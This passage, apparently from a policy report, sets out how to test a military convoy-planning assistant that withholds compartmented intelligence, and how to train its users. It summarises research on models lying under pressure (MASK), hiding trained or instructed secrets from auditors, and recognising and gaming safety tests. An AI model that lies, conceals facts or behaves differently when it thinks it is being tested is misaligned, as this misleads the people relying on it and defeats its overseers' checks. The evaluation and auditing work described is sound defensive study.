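To measure harm to users' decisions, testers have to observe planners doing realistic tasks, some with the assistant and some with only the ordinary records. They count how often each group picks a road with a hidden warning. Suppose 30% of planners without the assistant pick such a road, because the rest telephone the deconfliction officer, and 45% of those with the assistant do, because its answer looks complete. The assistant has then raised the rate of harmful choices by 15 percentage points, even if it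 never leaked, lied or left out the notice. Testers should also count how often safe roads are rejected, because an assistant could otherwise score well by making planners too cautious.

### Telling a lie from ignorance

Suppose an intelligence officer who is read into H asks about route B, and the assistant replies that it has no threat reports. The assistant may be lying, the search may have missed a report, or the model may have misread one. Each fault needs a different fix, so testers must first establish what information the model has.

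Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe a way to test whether a model lies in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a statement they know to be true or false, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no statement. If the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. They also put the model under pressure, for example by having it write a press statement that would read better with a false figure. Another model extracts the position taken in each answer, and software compares them. If the position taken under pressure differs from the belief, the model has lied. If the belief is wrong and the model repeats it under pressure, the model is inaccurate but honest.

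For the officer's question, testers would confirm from the system's records that the software passed the ambush report to the model. They would then ask several times, in neutral terms, whether any report mentions route B on Thursday. If the model finds the warning every time in answer to these neutral questions but denies it when a commander demands a quick yes or no, that is a false denial. If it can't find the warning when asked neutrally either, the agency needs to fix how the model reads reports.

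### What a MASK score is worth to a buyer

The MASK honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies. Among ten leading models that Ren and colleagues compared in early 2025, the percentage of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

Later models have done much better. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard based on 500 unpublished examples, showed scores from about 42 to 96 in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking), a model from 2025, shared first place with 95.3. A score of 96 still means one lie in every 25 examples, but the examples are meant to provoke lies, so the rate in normal use should be lower.

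However, a high score would not show that the convoy assistant avoids deceiving users. Evasive answers and answers from a model with no consistent belief do not count as lies, and Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25% to 35% of responses. Silent omissions count as evasive. The LessWrong post announcing the benchmark, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, acknowledges that such omissions manipulate what users believe but leaves measuring them to future work. An assistant could therefore describe route B's paving and bridges without mentioning the ambush and lose no points.

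The most relevant examples are the 27% in which the operator's instructions give the model facts privately and encourage it to tell the user something else. A buyer should ask for the score on those examples alone, using the exact model version being offered. The date of the score also matters, because xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists a correction to its MASK result made five days after the card was first published.

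### Secrets the buyer does not know about

MASK works when testers know which fact to ask about. A buyer may also worry about things nobody has mentioned, such as a vendor's hidden rule or a secret accidentally included in the training data.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave advice suited to a woman but said it could not tell the user's gender. Another followed coded instructions that it would not reveal, and a third gave hints about a secret word. A smaller model then acted as auditor and tried to work out each secret. Some of its techniques needed only the audited model's inputs and outputs, such as starting that model's reply and letting it continue, or having it write the user's side of the conversation. Others read the audited model's internal activity.

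With those two input-and-output techniques, the auditor found the secret more than 90% of the time when it was the user's gender or the coded instructions. The techniques did worse on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed, although asking for it in another language helped. Reading the model's internal activity worked less well but still beat plain questioning, except on the secret word. Adding random noise to that activity helped little.

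These success rates somewhat overstate how well an auditor would do in practice. Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret to look for and allowed it five guesses at the coded instruction, and random guessing would get the user's gender right half the time. An auditor of a military system might not know whether to look for a place, a person or a rule. A buyer should still ask for the ability to write the opening words of the model's replies, which not every vendor's interface allows. The buyer should deny ordinary users this ability, because a spy could use it too.

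In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether they could tell that a model was concealing something from its writing on unrelated subjects alone. They fine-tuned some models and instructed others to hide what they knew about one of five topics, such as athletes or wars, unless the user supplied a password. They then trained a classifier to distinguish short stories written by these models from those written by honest versions. In the realistic tests, the classifier's training data included neither the model nor the topic under audit.

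The classifier detected fine-tuned concealment with about 98% accuracy, apparently because fine-tuning had made the writing less fluent and more repetitive. It detected instructed concealment with 63% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Ten graduate students scored 70% on fine-tuned concealment and 64% on instructed concealment, but they often disagreed with each other. When Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were instructed to conceal, the classifier did no better than chance, even after training on stories from the same model. A larger classifier did not help. In a separate comparison, fine-tuned concealment was detectable at every model size, but the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters.

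This seems to contradict Holtzman and West, who found that larger Llama models revealed more about a secret word in their stories. But the reader in their study knew which words to look for, while this classifier had to find a general sign of concealment. A tester who knows about the ambush report also knows what to look for, and so has the easier task.

Concealment by instruction should worry buyers most, because vendors and operators routinely put hidden instructions ahead of a conversation. If a vendor instructed a large model to play down some subject, a buyer probably could not tell from its answers on other subjects. Ashok and colleagues recommend querying the model without a hidden prompt and giving auditors its parameters. An agency that runs the model in its own enclave can at least remove the instructions. An agency that uses the model through a vendor's cloud, as under OpenAI's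 agreement, has to negotiate a test session without them or trust the vendor's account of what they contain. Fine-tuned concealment could also be harder to find than these results suggest, since a careful vendor would not deliver a model whose writing had visibly deteriorated.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wants a testbed for deceptive strategies among AI agents that relies only on inputs and outputs. Researchers who study lying in models tend to want more access. EleutherAI was one of 19 teams that competed in July 2026 to build AI lie detectors, and its *Aletheia Retrospective* argues that a scientific investigation needs models open enough to study.

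### How many trials are enough

Suppose the assistant completes *n* independent trials without a false denial. If its true false-denial rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Thirty trials without a false denial rule out only rates above about 10%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the agency needs about 3,000 such trials. The assistant may treat each role differently, so testing eight roles takes about 24,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a headquarters whose planners ask about 40 routes with hidden warnings each year would get about one false denial every 25 years.

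A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim to about 4,700. If the vendor then fixes the fault, the count starts again, because the agency is now testing a different system.

Testing more roles also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 in every role, the chance that at least one of the eight would pass is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. For 95% confidence about all eight together, the agency would need about 5,100 trials per role, or roughly 41,000 in total.

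It is harder to collect independent answers than to collect many answers. If testers write 300 scenarios and reword each one ten times, they get 3,000 answers. But if results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, those answers provide only as much information as about 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 545 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1 in 180.

People can't closely read 24,000 answers, so another model will have to judge most of them. In a check of 150 MASK examples, the automated result agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time, which is far too inaccurate for measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the judge misses a fifth of false denials, the test needs 3,750 clean trials instead of 3,000. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 24,000 trials will produce 240 false alarms that people have to check.

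### A test plan for the convoy assistant

The assistant in the sample contract searches only documents that its user may read, and the contract bans it from saying that no information exists, even when that is true. The ban simplifies scoring because any such statement is a failure.

Five of the eight roles are not read into H: the convoy planner, the commander, the convoy leader, the planner in the neighbouring unit and the analyst writing the threat assessment. The other three are an intelligence officer, the deconfliction officer and an inspector, who are all read in. The test would run as follows:

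1. Engineers copy the system into a separate part of the enclave and create an invented compartment. Staff write about 3,000 scenarios based on old convoy plans, changing the places and dates, and give each one a restricted report.
2. Testers use the intelligence officer's account to ask about each report three times in neutral terms. If the model cannot find a report, they record a search failure and replace the scenario.
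3. They ask about each scenario in all eight roles, under the kinds of pressure that real users apply. A commander wants one word, or a planner says the trucks leave in ten minutes.
4. They remove the restricted reports and repeat the questions for the five roles without access, so that readers can compare the paired answers.
5. A judging model scores everything. People check each answer it flags and a random sample of the rest.
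6. Planners who have not seen the scenarios choose routes, with and without the assistant.

| Measure | Who | Trials | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | Five roles not read in | 15,000, plus the paired answers | No leaks, and readers right about half the time on the pairs |
| False-denial rate | All eight roles | 24,000 | No denials of any kind |
| Notice rate | All eight roles | The same 24,000 | Identical notice on every answer |
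| Wrongful withholding | Three roles read in | 9,000 of the same trials | Refusals below 1%, and no silent omissions |
| Harm to the decision | Planners in an exercise | 160 decisions with the assistant, 160 without | No increase in dangerous routes chosen |

The 1% allowance for refusals is a judgment, and an agency whose officers have no other quick source should set it lower. The figure of 160 decisions per group comes from the formula given earlier for comparing two rates, and would usually be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 45%. Twenty planners making eight decisions each would supply them, but one person's decisions are not fully independent, so a larger group would be safer.

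### Testers have to know the secret

Any cleared tester can work with an invented compartment. Real compartments have different labels, names and kinds of report, so the agency must test those too, and only people who are read in can do it properly. A tester outside H who reads "Patrol logs up to Tuesday show no attacks" cannot tell whether the library also held a warning. If the system allows true denials, that tester could not recognise a false denial either.

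If the agency has ten compartments, it may need ten small test teams, because few people, if any, will be read into all ten. The test results can also be secret. A finding that the assistant concealed 12 warnings about roads, for example, reveals what sort of reporting the compartment contains. Each team should therefore keep the details inside its compartment and release only a pass or a fail. If the existence of a special access program is secret, the team should share even the pass or fail only with officials who are read into the program.

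### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that its scenario was probably fictional. More broadly, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

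The 3/*n* bound assumes that the assistant responds to test questions as it would to real ones. If it does not, 24,000 trials without a failure show only how it behaves in tests. Realistic material reduces this problem. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts written by models because placeholder names such as "ABC Company" can reveal that a prompt is a test. Scenarios adapted from old convoy plans should also be more convincing than invented ones.

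Reviewing answers from real use shows how the assistant behaves when it is not being tested. The log in the sample contract records each question and any restricted report that bears on it, so reviewers who are read in can score a sample of the answers. At 40 relevant questions a year, reaching 3,000 would take 75 years, and a first year with no misleading answers would rule out only rates above about 7%. That is still enough to expose an assistant that behaves well in tests but routinely misleads people afterwards. Testers should not try to speed this up by planting invented warnings in the live library, because an officer might act on one.

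### MYSTIC DEPOT

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and ODNI asked industry to propose tools that could run much of this testing. The request, called MYSTIC DEPOT, was for an "evaluation harness", software that connects to any vendor's model, runs tests on it and scores the results. DefenseScoop reports that the harness had to work on classified clouds and on networks with no outside connection, simulate failing communications and launch automated attacks on the model.

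They also wanted methods for writing benchmarks, which had to cover unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work, resist gaming and use open models to set fair baselines, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) quotes a requirement to test whether people and AI achieve better results together than either does alone. An agency could use that comparison to measure harm to users' decisions. The published descriptions distinguish classification levels but don't mention compartments or false denials.

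Proposals were due by 24 March. The Defense Innovation Unit does not appear to have announced an award, though it may have chosen a vendor privately. An agency fielding an assistant now should not wait for the harness. It can store its scenarios and scoring rules separately from any vendor's software, so that a government harness could run them later. It can also offer the five measures to the team writing the Pentagon's assessment framework before the June 2027 deadline.

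## Preparing teams to rely on a system that withholds

Even when an assistant's wording passes every test, its users can still send convoys down dangerous roads if they believe it has searched everything. Whether the planner calls the deconfliction officer about route B depends on that belief, which an agency can influence through training and what it shows on screen. Armed forces have written doctrine on how people should work with machines, and psychologists have run experiments on the subject, but most of this work assumes that the machine is allowed to give reasons for its answers.

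### What teaming doctrine asks for

Human-machine teaming means dividing work between people and machines so that the team does better than either could alone. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018) gives the example of a 2005 chess tournament open to any mix of people and computers. Two amateurs with three computers won, beating grandmasters and entrants with more computing power. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, attributed their win to a better process for working with the machines.

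According to the ministry, people trust a system more when they understand how it works, can predict it and have often seen it succeed. Their trust also depends on the setting. The ministry wants troops to train with AI until they know its "strengths, weaknesses and critical limitations". It also warns that if AI filters information until only one choice looks rational, the result is "the illusion of a human made decision". A silent omission about route B has this effect, because the planner chooses the road after access rules have removed the only fact against it.

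The ministry's chapter on teaming treats a machine's limits as technical ones, such as poor judgment in situations unlike its training data. It doesn't discuss facts that a machine may not share with its operator. The ministry wants a "single information environment", in which information passes "unhindered from point of origin to point of need". It also wants whoever has the best view of a situation to be able to take control of the system that suits the task. For route B, that person is an officer read into compartment H. Need-to-know rules deliberately restrict the flow of information, so a force that wants both these rules and a single information environment has to give someone inside the compartment the authority to step in.

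Later British work has kept the emphasis on teams. The British Army (2022) titled its approach to robotics "Generating Human-Machine Teams". In *Decision-making*, Walker and Smeddle (2024) examined how such teams reach decisions, as groundwork for a joint concept note on command and control.

American policy also leaves the problem open. The Pentagon's AI principles of 2020 call for staff to have an "appropriate understanding" of AI systems and for methods and data sources that others can audit. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. On a classified network, though, users may not be allowed to know what the data sources are. The January 2026 AI strategy might reduce how much an assistant has to withhold because, as Courtney notes, it lets the Chief Digital and AI Office order the release of any department data to "cleared users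 with valid purpose". It is unclear how far that power extends to compartmented data.

In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, French Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, says people need "to be able to critique what we see from AI". The planner could critique a weak argument about bridge weights, but not the absence of a report they had never heard of.

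### The transparency model

Much of the research on what information a machine should give its operator uses the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Situation awareness means noticing what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes the model's three levels. At level 1, the machine shows its aims, status and plan. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds its forecast and the forecast's uncertainty.

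| Level | What the machine shows | If the assistant has the ambush report | If it searches only the planner's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aims, status and plan | Recommending another route hints at a problem with route B | It can show everything |
| 2 | Reasoning | The main reason is the secret itself | It can show every reason, because none is restricted |
| 3 | Forecast and uncertainty | A high risk for Thursday reveals the warning | Its forecast is too optimistic whenever another compartment holds a warning |

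An assistant that has the report cannot follow the model without leaking. Filtering what the assistant can retrieve removes the conflict over reasons, but its stated uncertainty then doesn't account for anything the filter withheld.

The experiments suggest that operators would lose a lot if a designer dropped the reasoning altogether, because reasons often seem to help people more than the other information on the display. Chen and colleagues accept, though, that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

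### What the experiments found

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people direct uncrewed vehicles with the help of a software agent. For each mission, the agent recommended one plan and offered a fallback. Participants did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight. Bhaskara reports that participants accepted good recommendations about 76% of the time when they saw only the plan, 87% when they also saw the reasons, and 89% when the display also showed uncertainty. The last two figures did not differ significantly. The extra information did not slow people down or increase their workload.

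Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports that people again did best when they saw everything, but this time they took longer to decide. Bhaskara points out that the replication's accuracy results came without significance tests.

The 2018 paper also describes an experiment much like the convoy case. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while an agent called RoboLeader recommended changes of route. Four of its six recommendations in each scenario were right. One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. Another also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. People who saw the reason alone were less complacent and chose better routes. Adding the report's age undid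 the gain, possibly because people were unsure what an hour-old report of fog implied. In a second experiment, participants had information about both the original route and the alternative. Reasons then helped little and seemed to hurt people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

A deconfliction officer who says only "not that route" gives the planner about as little explanation as RoboLeader gave the people who saw no reasons. Obeying without question is fine when the officer is right, but the planner can't tell if the officer has confused route B with route D. A second person inside the compartment should therefore check each ruling.

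More recent work found that showing people the reasons for advice mostly helps them accept it when it is right. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles on each of 200 missions, with advice from a program called the Recommender that was right 75% of the time. A basic display showed how much weight the program gave to time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and a fuller one also showed how it had scored each vehicle. Among students who saw no confidence ratings, the fuller display raised acceptance of good advice from 85% to 91%, while rejection of bad advice barely changed, from 72% to 73%.

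The other students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which their training had defined as 90% and 60%. They rejected 74% of bad advice when the Recommender was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. But lower confidence also led them to reject more good advice, so the ratings brought no overall gain.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military, and found an overall benefit with many exceptions. Twelve of the studies used students or other non-experts, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. One of the few with professionals involved licensed nuclear plant operators. They reported better awareness when the automation announced what had failed and why, but not when it announced only what had failed.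 This is some evidence that experts need reasons too, although the questionnaire may have measured how confident the operators felt more than how much they knew.

None of these experiments involved a machine that deliberately kept something from its user. More importantly, participants could find the mistakes. Mercado's agent went wrong because it lacked outside information, such as intelligence, which the participants had received in separate messages. Tatasciore's students had a map showing the rain or other hazard that the Recommender had missed. The convoy planner has no other way to learn about the ambush. A full and honest explanation about paving and bridges may make the planner more certain that route B is safe.

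### Evidence on over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines cases involving Tesla cars, airliners, and army and navy air defences. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet that their system had misidentified, killing three airmen. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* places automation bias first among the dangers in military human-machine teams.

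*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is probably the largest study of who is prone to this bias. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the instructions described the adviser as highly competent.

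Generative AI has spread through the Pentagon so quickly that many of its users there probably know only a little about it. A short introductory course could move some people from mild suspicion to over-reliance. The study cannot confirm this, because it compared members of the public at one point in time and trained no one.

Horowitz (2026), writing about nuclear-armed states, expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. That seems plausible for mistakes such as invented citations, which experienced users learn to look for. It is less convincing for omissions caused by access rules, because a planner can understand language models well and still not know how much reporting compartment H contains.

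A reliable assistant makes the problem harder. In an earlier experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, Gegoff and colleagues told people in advance how reliable a program was. Fuller displays helped people reject bad advice from a less reliable program but did not stop them accepting it from a more reliable one, perhaps because they no longer looked closely. The convoy assistant would look reliable because most roads without a visible warning are safe.

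Research on language models suggests the same, though little of it concerns soldiers. Defense One reported in March 2026 that Wharton researchers had found that people spent less and less time checking a model's answers and followed its judgment even when they knew it was wrong. A Princeton study found that ordinary conversations with a popular chatbot made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. A paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory, the closest of these to a military study, is about how language models make their users think alike. Morteza Dehghani, who helped write it, told Defense One that the models may discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that catch rare exceptions. A planner's unease about a road that has been quiet for too long is one such hunch.

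Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring such effects or trying to keep its users sharp. No public experiment seems to have tested how military staff use a language model that withholds information from them.

### The planner's estimate

A simple calculation shows what it costs to think that the assistant has seen everything. Suppose that 10% of routes face a threat, that the army's sources catch 90% of threats, and that access rules hide a third of the caught threats from the planner. Suppose also that the sources never raise a false alarm. For every 1,000 routes:

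1. 100 face a threat and 900 do not.
2. The sources catch 90 of the 100 threats and miss 10.
3. The planner can see reports of 60 of the 90 caught threats. The other 30 are in compartments closed to the planner.
4. The assistant finds no threat report for the remaining 940 routes, which are the 900 safe ones, the 30 with a restricted warning and the 10 with a threat that nobody caught.

The risk on a route that looks clear is therefore

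P(*threat* | *no report visible*) = (30 + 10) / 940 ≈ 4.3%

A planner who believes the view is complete counts only the threats that the sources missed:

10 / (900 + 10) ≈ 1.1%

The true risk is almost four times what this planner thinks, even though the assistant said nothing false. If the commander accepts routes with a risk of up to 2%, the planner will approve a road the commander would have rejected.

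The result depends on how much the access rules hide.

| Share of caught threats hidden from the planner | Risk on a route that looks clear |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| One tenth | 2.1% |
| One third | 4.3% |
| Half | 5.8% |
| All | 10.0% |

In the last row, the absence of a report provides no information, so the planner should stay at the original 10%. Planners do not need the exact share, which an agency may want to keep secret. Anyone who guesses between a tenth and a half will estimate a risk between 2.1% and 5.8%, and any figure in that range is closer to the truth than 1.1%. False alarms would slightly raise every estimate except the one in the last row, because some safe routes would no longer look clear.

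Experience will not quickly correct the mistake. At a risk of 4.3% per route, ten clear-looking routes in a row have a 65% chance of being free of threats. If the planner could see everything, the chance would be 90%. Ten quiet trips are therefore common in both cases and give the planner little evidence of which case applies. They still build trust, since the Ministry of Defence lists having often seen a system work as one of the reasons people trust it.

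A call to the deconfliction officer does change the risk. If the officer checks all 940 routes and rules out the 30 with a restricted warning, 910 remain, of which 10 face a threat. The risk is then 1.1%, which is what the overconfident planner had assumed.

### What to put on the screen

The sample contract requires the assistant to state which records it searched, but the assistant should also explain what their dates imply. The RoboLeader experiment suggests that a bare date can confuse people. For example, the assistant should write "Patrol logs end on Tuesday, so they cannot show anything that happened on Wednesday" instead of "Patrol logs up to Tuesday", which leaves the planner more to work out.

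Confidence should allow for threats that access rules may hide. In the example, an assistant that accounts for how often sources miss threats, but not for access rules, would be 98.9% confident that a clear-looking route is safe. The uniform correction described earlier, which someone with full access would supply, would lower this to 95.7%.

In some areas, agents supply most of the warnings, and access rules may hide nearly all of those warnings. A separate correction for each area would be more accurate, but a spy could use it to work out where the army has agents. One figure for a whole region is safer. If even that is too sensitive, the notice can omit the figure and just state that the risk is higher than the visible records suggest.

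A lower confidence number could also make planners reject good roads, as the Recommender's lower confidence made students reject good advice. That is another reason for the notice to name the deconfliction officer, who can tell the planner which roads to avoid.

In two studies for the National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that people performed better and were more engaged when they could choose how much explanation an AI system gave them. An agency could let planners expand or collapse the reasons behind an answer, but it should not let them hide the notice or the contact.

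### Rehearsing with withheld facts

In normal work, users rarely find out when an assistant has withheld something. If it withholds a warning about a possible attack on a convoy and no attack happens, the planner never hears about the warning. If the convoy is attacked, the investigation may be secret too. Training can give users the feedback they otherwise lack.

The students in Tatasciore's study completed 200 missions in a two-hour session and learned after each one whether they and the Recommender had been right. A drill for planners could copy this format with invented routes and an invented compartment. At the rates in the example, about 188 of 200 routes would look clear, and 8 of those would face a threat. The compartment would hold warnings about 6 of these threats, and the sources would have missed the other 2. The planner could accept each route, reject it, or spend a little time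 calling a simulated deconfliction officer. The screen would then show what was on the road and whether a call would have revealed the problem.

Instructors should keep the rates realistic. If half the roads in a drill conceal an ambush, planners will learn to distrust every answer and will take longer, possibly more dangerous detours in real operations. The two cases in which a call does not help are also worth keeping, so that planners do not come to think the officer's approval makes a road safe.

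A larger exercise can test whether the warning about gaps reaches people who never see the assistant's screen. Instructors give an invented ambush report to the read-in officers. They then follow the plan from the planner to the commander, the convoy leader and the neighbouring unit, asking each person what he or she thinks the search covered. If the planner knew about the gap but the written order calls the route "clear", the fault is in how the staff write orders, and changing the assistant will not fix it. Commanders can practise asking who with fuller access has checked the route.

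The Pentagon already has occasions to prepare teams for an assistant that withholds information. Courtney notes that under the January strategy, exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a funding review. The 2026 defence act also requires the department's mandatory cybersecurity training to cover AI. That training will probably concentrate on what users should not type into an assistant, but it could easily cover what the assistant may leave out.

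Rehearsal creates a security risk, because people who learn to notice gaps also get better at guessing secrets. A planner who compares the answers for routes A, B and C to find an unexpected omission is doing what a spy would do. Trainers should therefore give planners credit for checking every route they intend to use, but not for working out which routes have a restricted warning.

### Whether people will ignore the notice

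People stop noticing messages that never change. Hospital staff who hear hundreds of alarms in a shift, most of which need no action, learn to ignore them. Planners have even less reason to read the convoy notice, because it has to appear on every answer to avoid revealing which ones leave something out.

In the example, planners lose most of the protection if they call the officer about only a fifth of the routes that look clear. The officer then catches 6 of the 30 restricted warnings, and the risk on the routes they use is still 3.6%. The risk falls to 2.4% if they call about three fifths of the routes, and to 1.1% if they call about all of them.

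Changing the notice's wording or colour every week, for all users at once, might help people keep noticing it without revealing what is withheld. A prompt at the moment of decision would probably help more. When the planner submits a route, the software could display a prompt to enter who has checked it. The prompt would appear for every submission, so it would reveal nothing about route B.

The most dependable answer is for software to send every proposed route to the deconfliction officer automatically and keep the plan in draft until the officer clears it, so the check does not rely on the planner's attention. The notice then explains a step that happens anyway. This slows planning, and a unit under fire may not be able to wait.

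It could also move the problem to the officer, who would refuse only about 30 of every 940 routes that look clear and might start approving them without checking them. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that simply monitoring a system holds people's attention poorly, and that people who have not been engaged struggle to react in time. The proposed second assistant, which would work inside the compartment, should therefore do the matching, so that the officer reviews only possible conflicts. The drill should also include the officer and some conflicts that the second assistant misses.

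Automatic checks work only for plans that can be entered in a standard form. The analyst writing the area's threat assessment has no route to submit, and other units will rely on the assessment for weeks. The notice may be the analyst's only sign that the search was incomplete, so the assessment should list the records it is based on and name someone with fuller access who has reviewed its conclusions.

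## Emergency release, records and oversight

These checks can all fail on the same night. The planner may forget to call, the deconfliction officer may approve the route without checking it, and the second assistant in compartment H may not match the convoy to the ambush report until the trucks have left. Someone then has a few minutes to decide whether to tell the drivers a secret that could get an agent killed.

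### The emergency rule

Under Section 4.2(b) of U.S. Executive Order 13526, an agency head "or any designee" may disclose classified information in an emergency with an imminent threat to life. They may disclose it to people who are not otherwise eligible to receive it, even if the agency that produced it normally has to consent first. The information stays classified afterwards.

The regulations under the order, in eCFR's *Safeguarding*, require the official to release as little classified information as possible to as few people as possible, brief them on protecting it, and get signed nondisclosure agreements. The official must also report the release to the originating agency within 72 hours if the emergency permits, and within 30 days at most. The report covers what the official disclosed, to whom, how and why, as well as how the recipients are protecting the information and what briefings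 they had.

A convoy leader cannot sign an agreement over the radio. The Department of Homeland Security's version of the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, lets officials give an urgent warning aloud and collect the signature later. It also cuts the 30 days to seven. A military command could sensibly adopt both changes.

An order such as "Do not use route B" may not need the emergency rule, because the deconfliction officer can rule out a route without giving a reason. The rule matters when an order is not enough. For example, if the trucks are two kilometres from the ambush, the leader may need to know where the attackers are before deciding whether to stop or turn around. The agency should name officers inside H as designees in advance, because contacting the agency head at four in the morning could take too long.

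### The duty to warn

The emergency rule only permits a warning, but Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in July 2015, requires one. FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) explains that the duty arises when an intelligence agency has credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The agency must warn the intended victim, whether American or foreign, or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The duty also applies when the target is a place.

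The agency can warn anonymously to protect its source. FAS recounts how Rick Francona and an armed CIA team visited an American missionary in northern Iraq in 1995 to warn of an Iranian death threat. They falsely said they were from the State Department, but the missionary needed only the warning to be true, and it was. Tear lines let an agency warn people and protect its source without lying. DHS's *Duty to Warn* (2018), an instruction to the department's intelligence staff, includes them in its procedures.

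A senior officer can waive the duty to warn, and two of the grounds could apply to the convoy. One is that a warning would unduly endanger sources or operations. The other is that the victim is at risk "only as a result of" taking part in an armed conflict, which may describe soldiers on a supply run. That ground would not cover a family driving to market on route B that morning, but no planner will ask the assistant about them. A waiver only removes the obligation to warn, so the army can still choose to protect its own drivers.

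| Rule | Who decides | Whom it covers | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526, section 4.2(b) | Agency head or designee | Anyone who needs the information because of an imminent threat to life | No deadline for the release; report to the originator within 72 hours if possible, 30 days at most |
| Directive 191 | The agency with the information; a senior officer can waive | Intended victims of any nationality, or their protectors | Before the threat is carried out; no general deadline in hours |
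| Section 6718 of the 2026 defence act | The same agency, after consulting the FBI when required | Americans inside the United States | Immediate notice to the FBI director, and to any federal protectors, once a warning is given |

Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) made the main recent change, shown in the last row. PolicyRisk's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials* gives the text of the section. Congress was mainly concerned about Iranian plots against former officials, so the section doesn't cover a convoy abroad. It requires the FBI to keep a record of every notice given under it.

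The older rules seem to have remained in force and unchanged in 2026. In August, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the executive order still defines the rules. In a March notice on AI, ISOO (2026) confirmed that the order and its regulations apply to classified information on AI systems. The notice does not cover recording what a system withholds. ODNI still lists Directive 191, and FAS's list shows no amendment since 2015.

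### Who should release the warning

When the second assistant finds a conflict, it should alert a read-in officer, who decides what leaves the compartment. The threshold for an alert can be low, because the officer is already cleared to read the ambush report.

The officer can remove the source from the warning and judge whether the rest would still expose the agent. If it would, there may be another way to protect the drivers, such as holding every convoy in the area until noon. A system that released facts on its own would also be easy to exploit. A spy could tell the assistant that lives were at risk, or invent convoys for every road and see which ones drew a warning. An officer might notice that a unit with six trucks had planned 20 convoys.

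The argument for letting the system release the fact itself is that people miss alerts, or follow rules that stop them passing on what they know, as the lead C-130 crew did in 1980. If the duty officer answers 95% of alerts in time and there are 40 relevant warnings a year, two a year would not be answered in time. A second officer who independently answers 95% would reduce that to one every ten years, but a network failure would probably cut off both officers at once.

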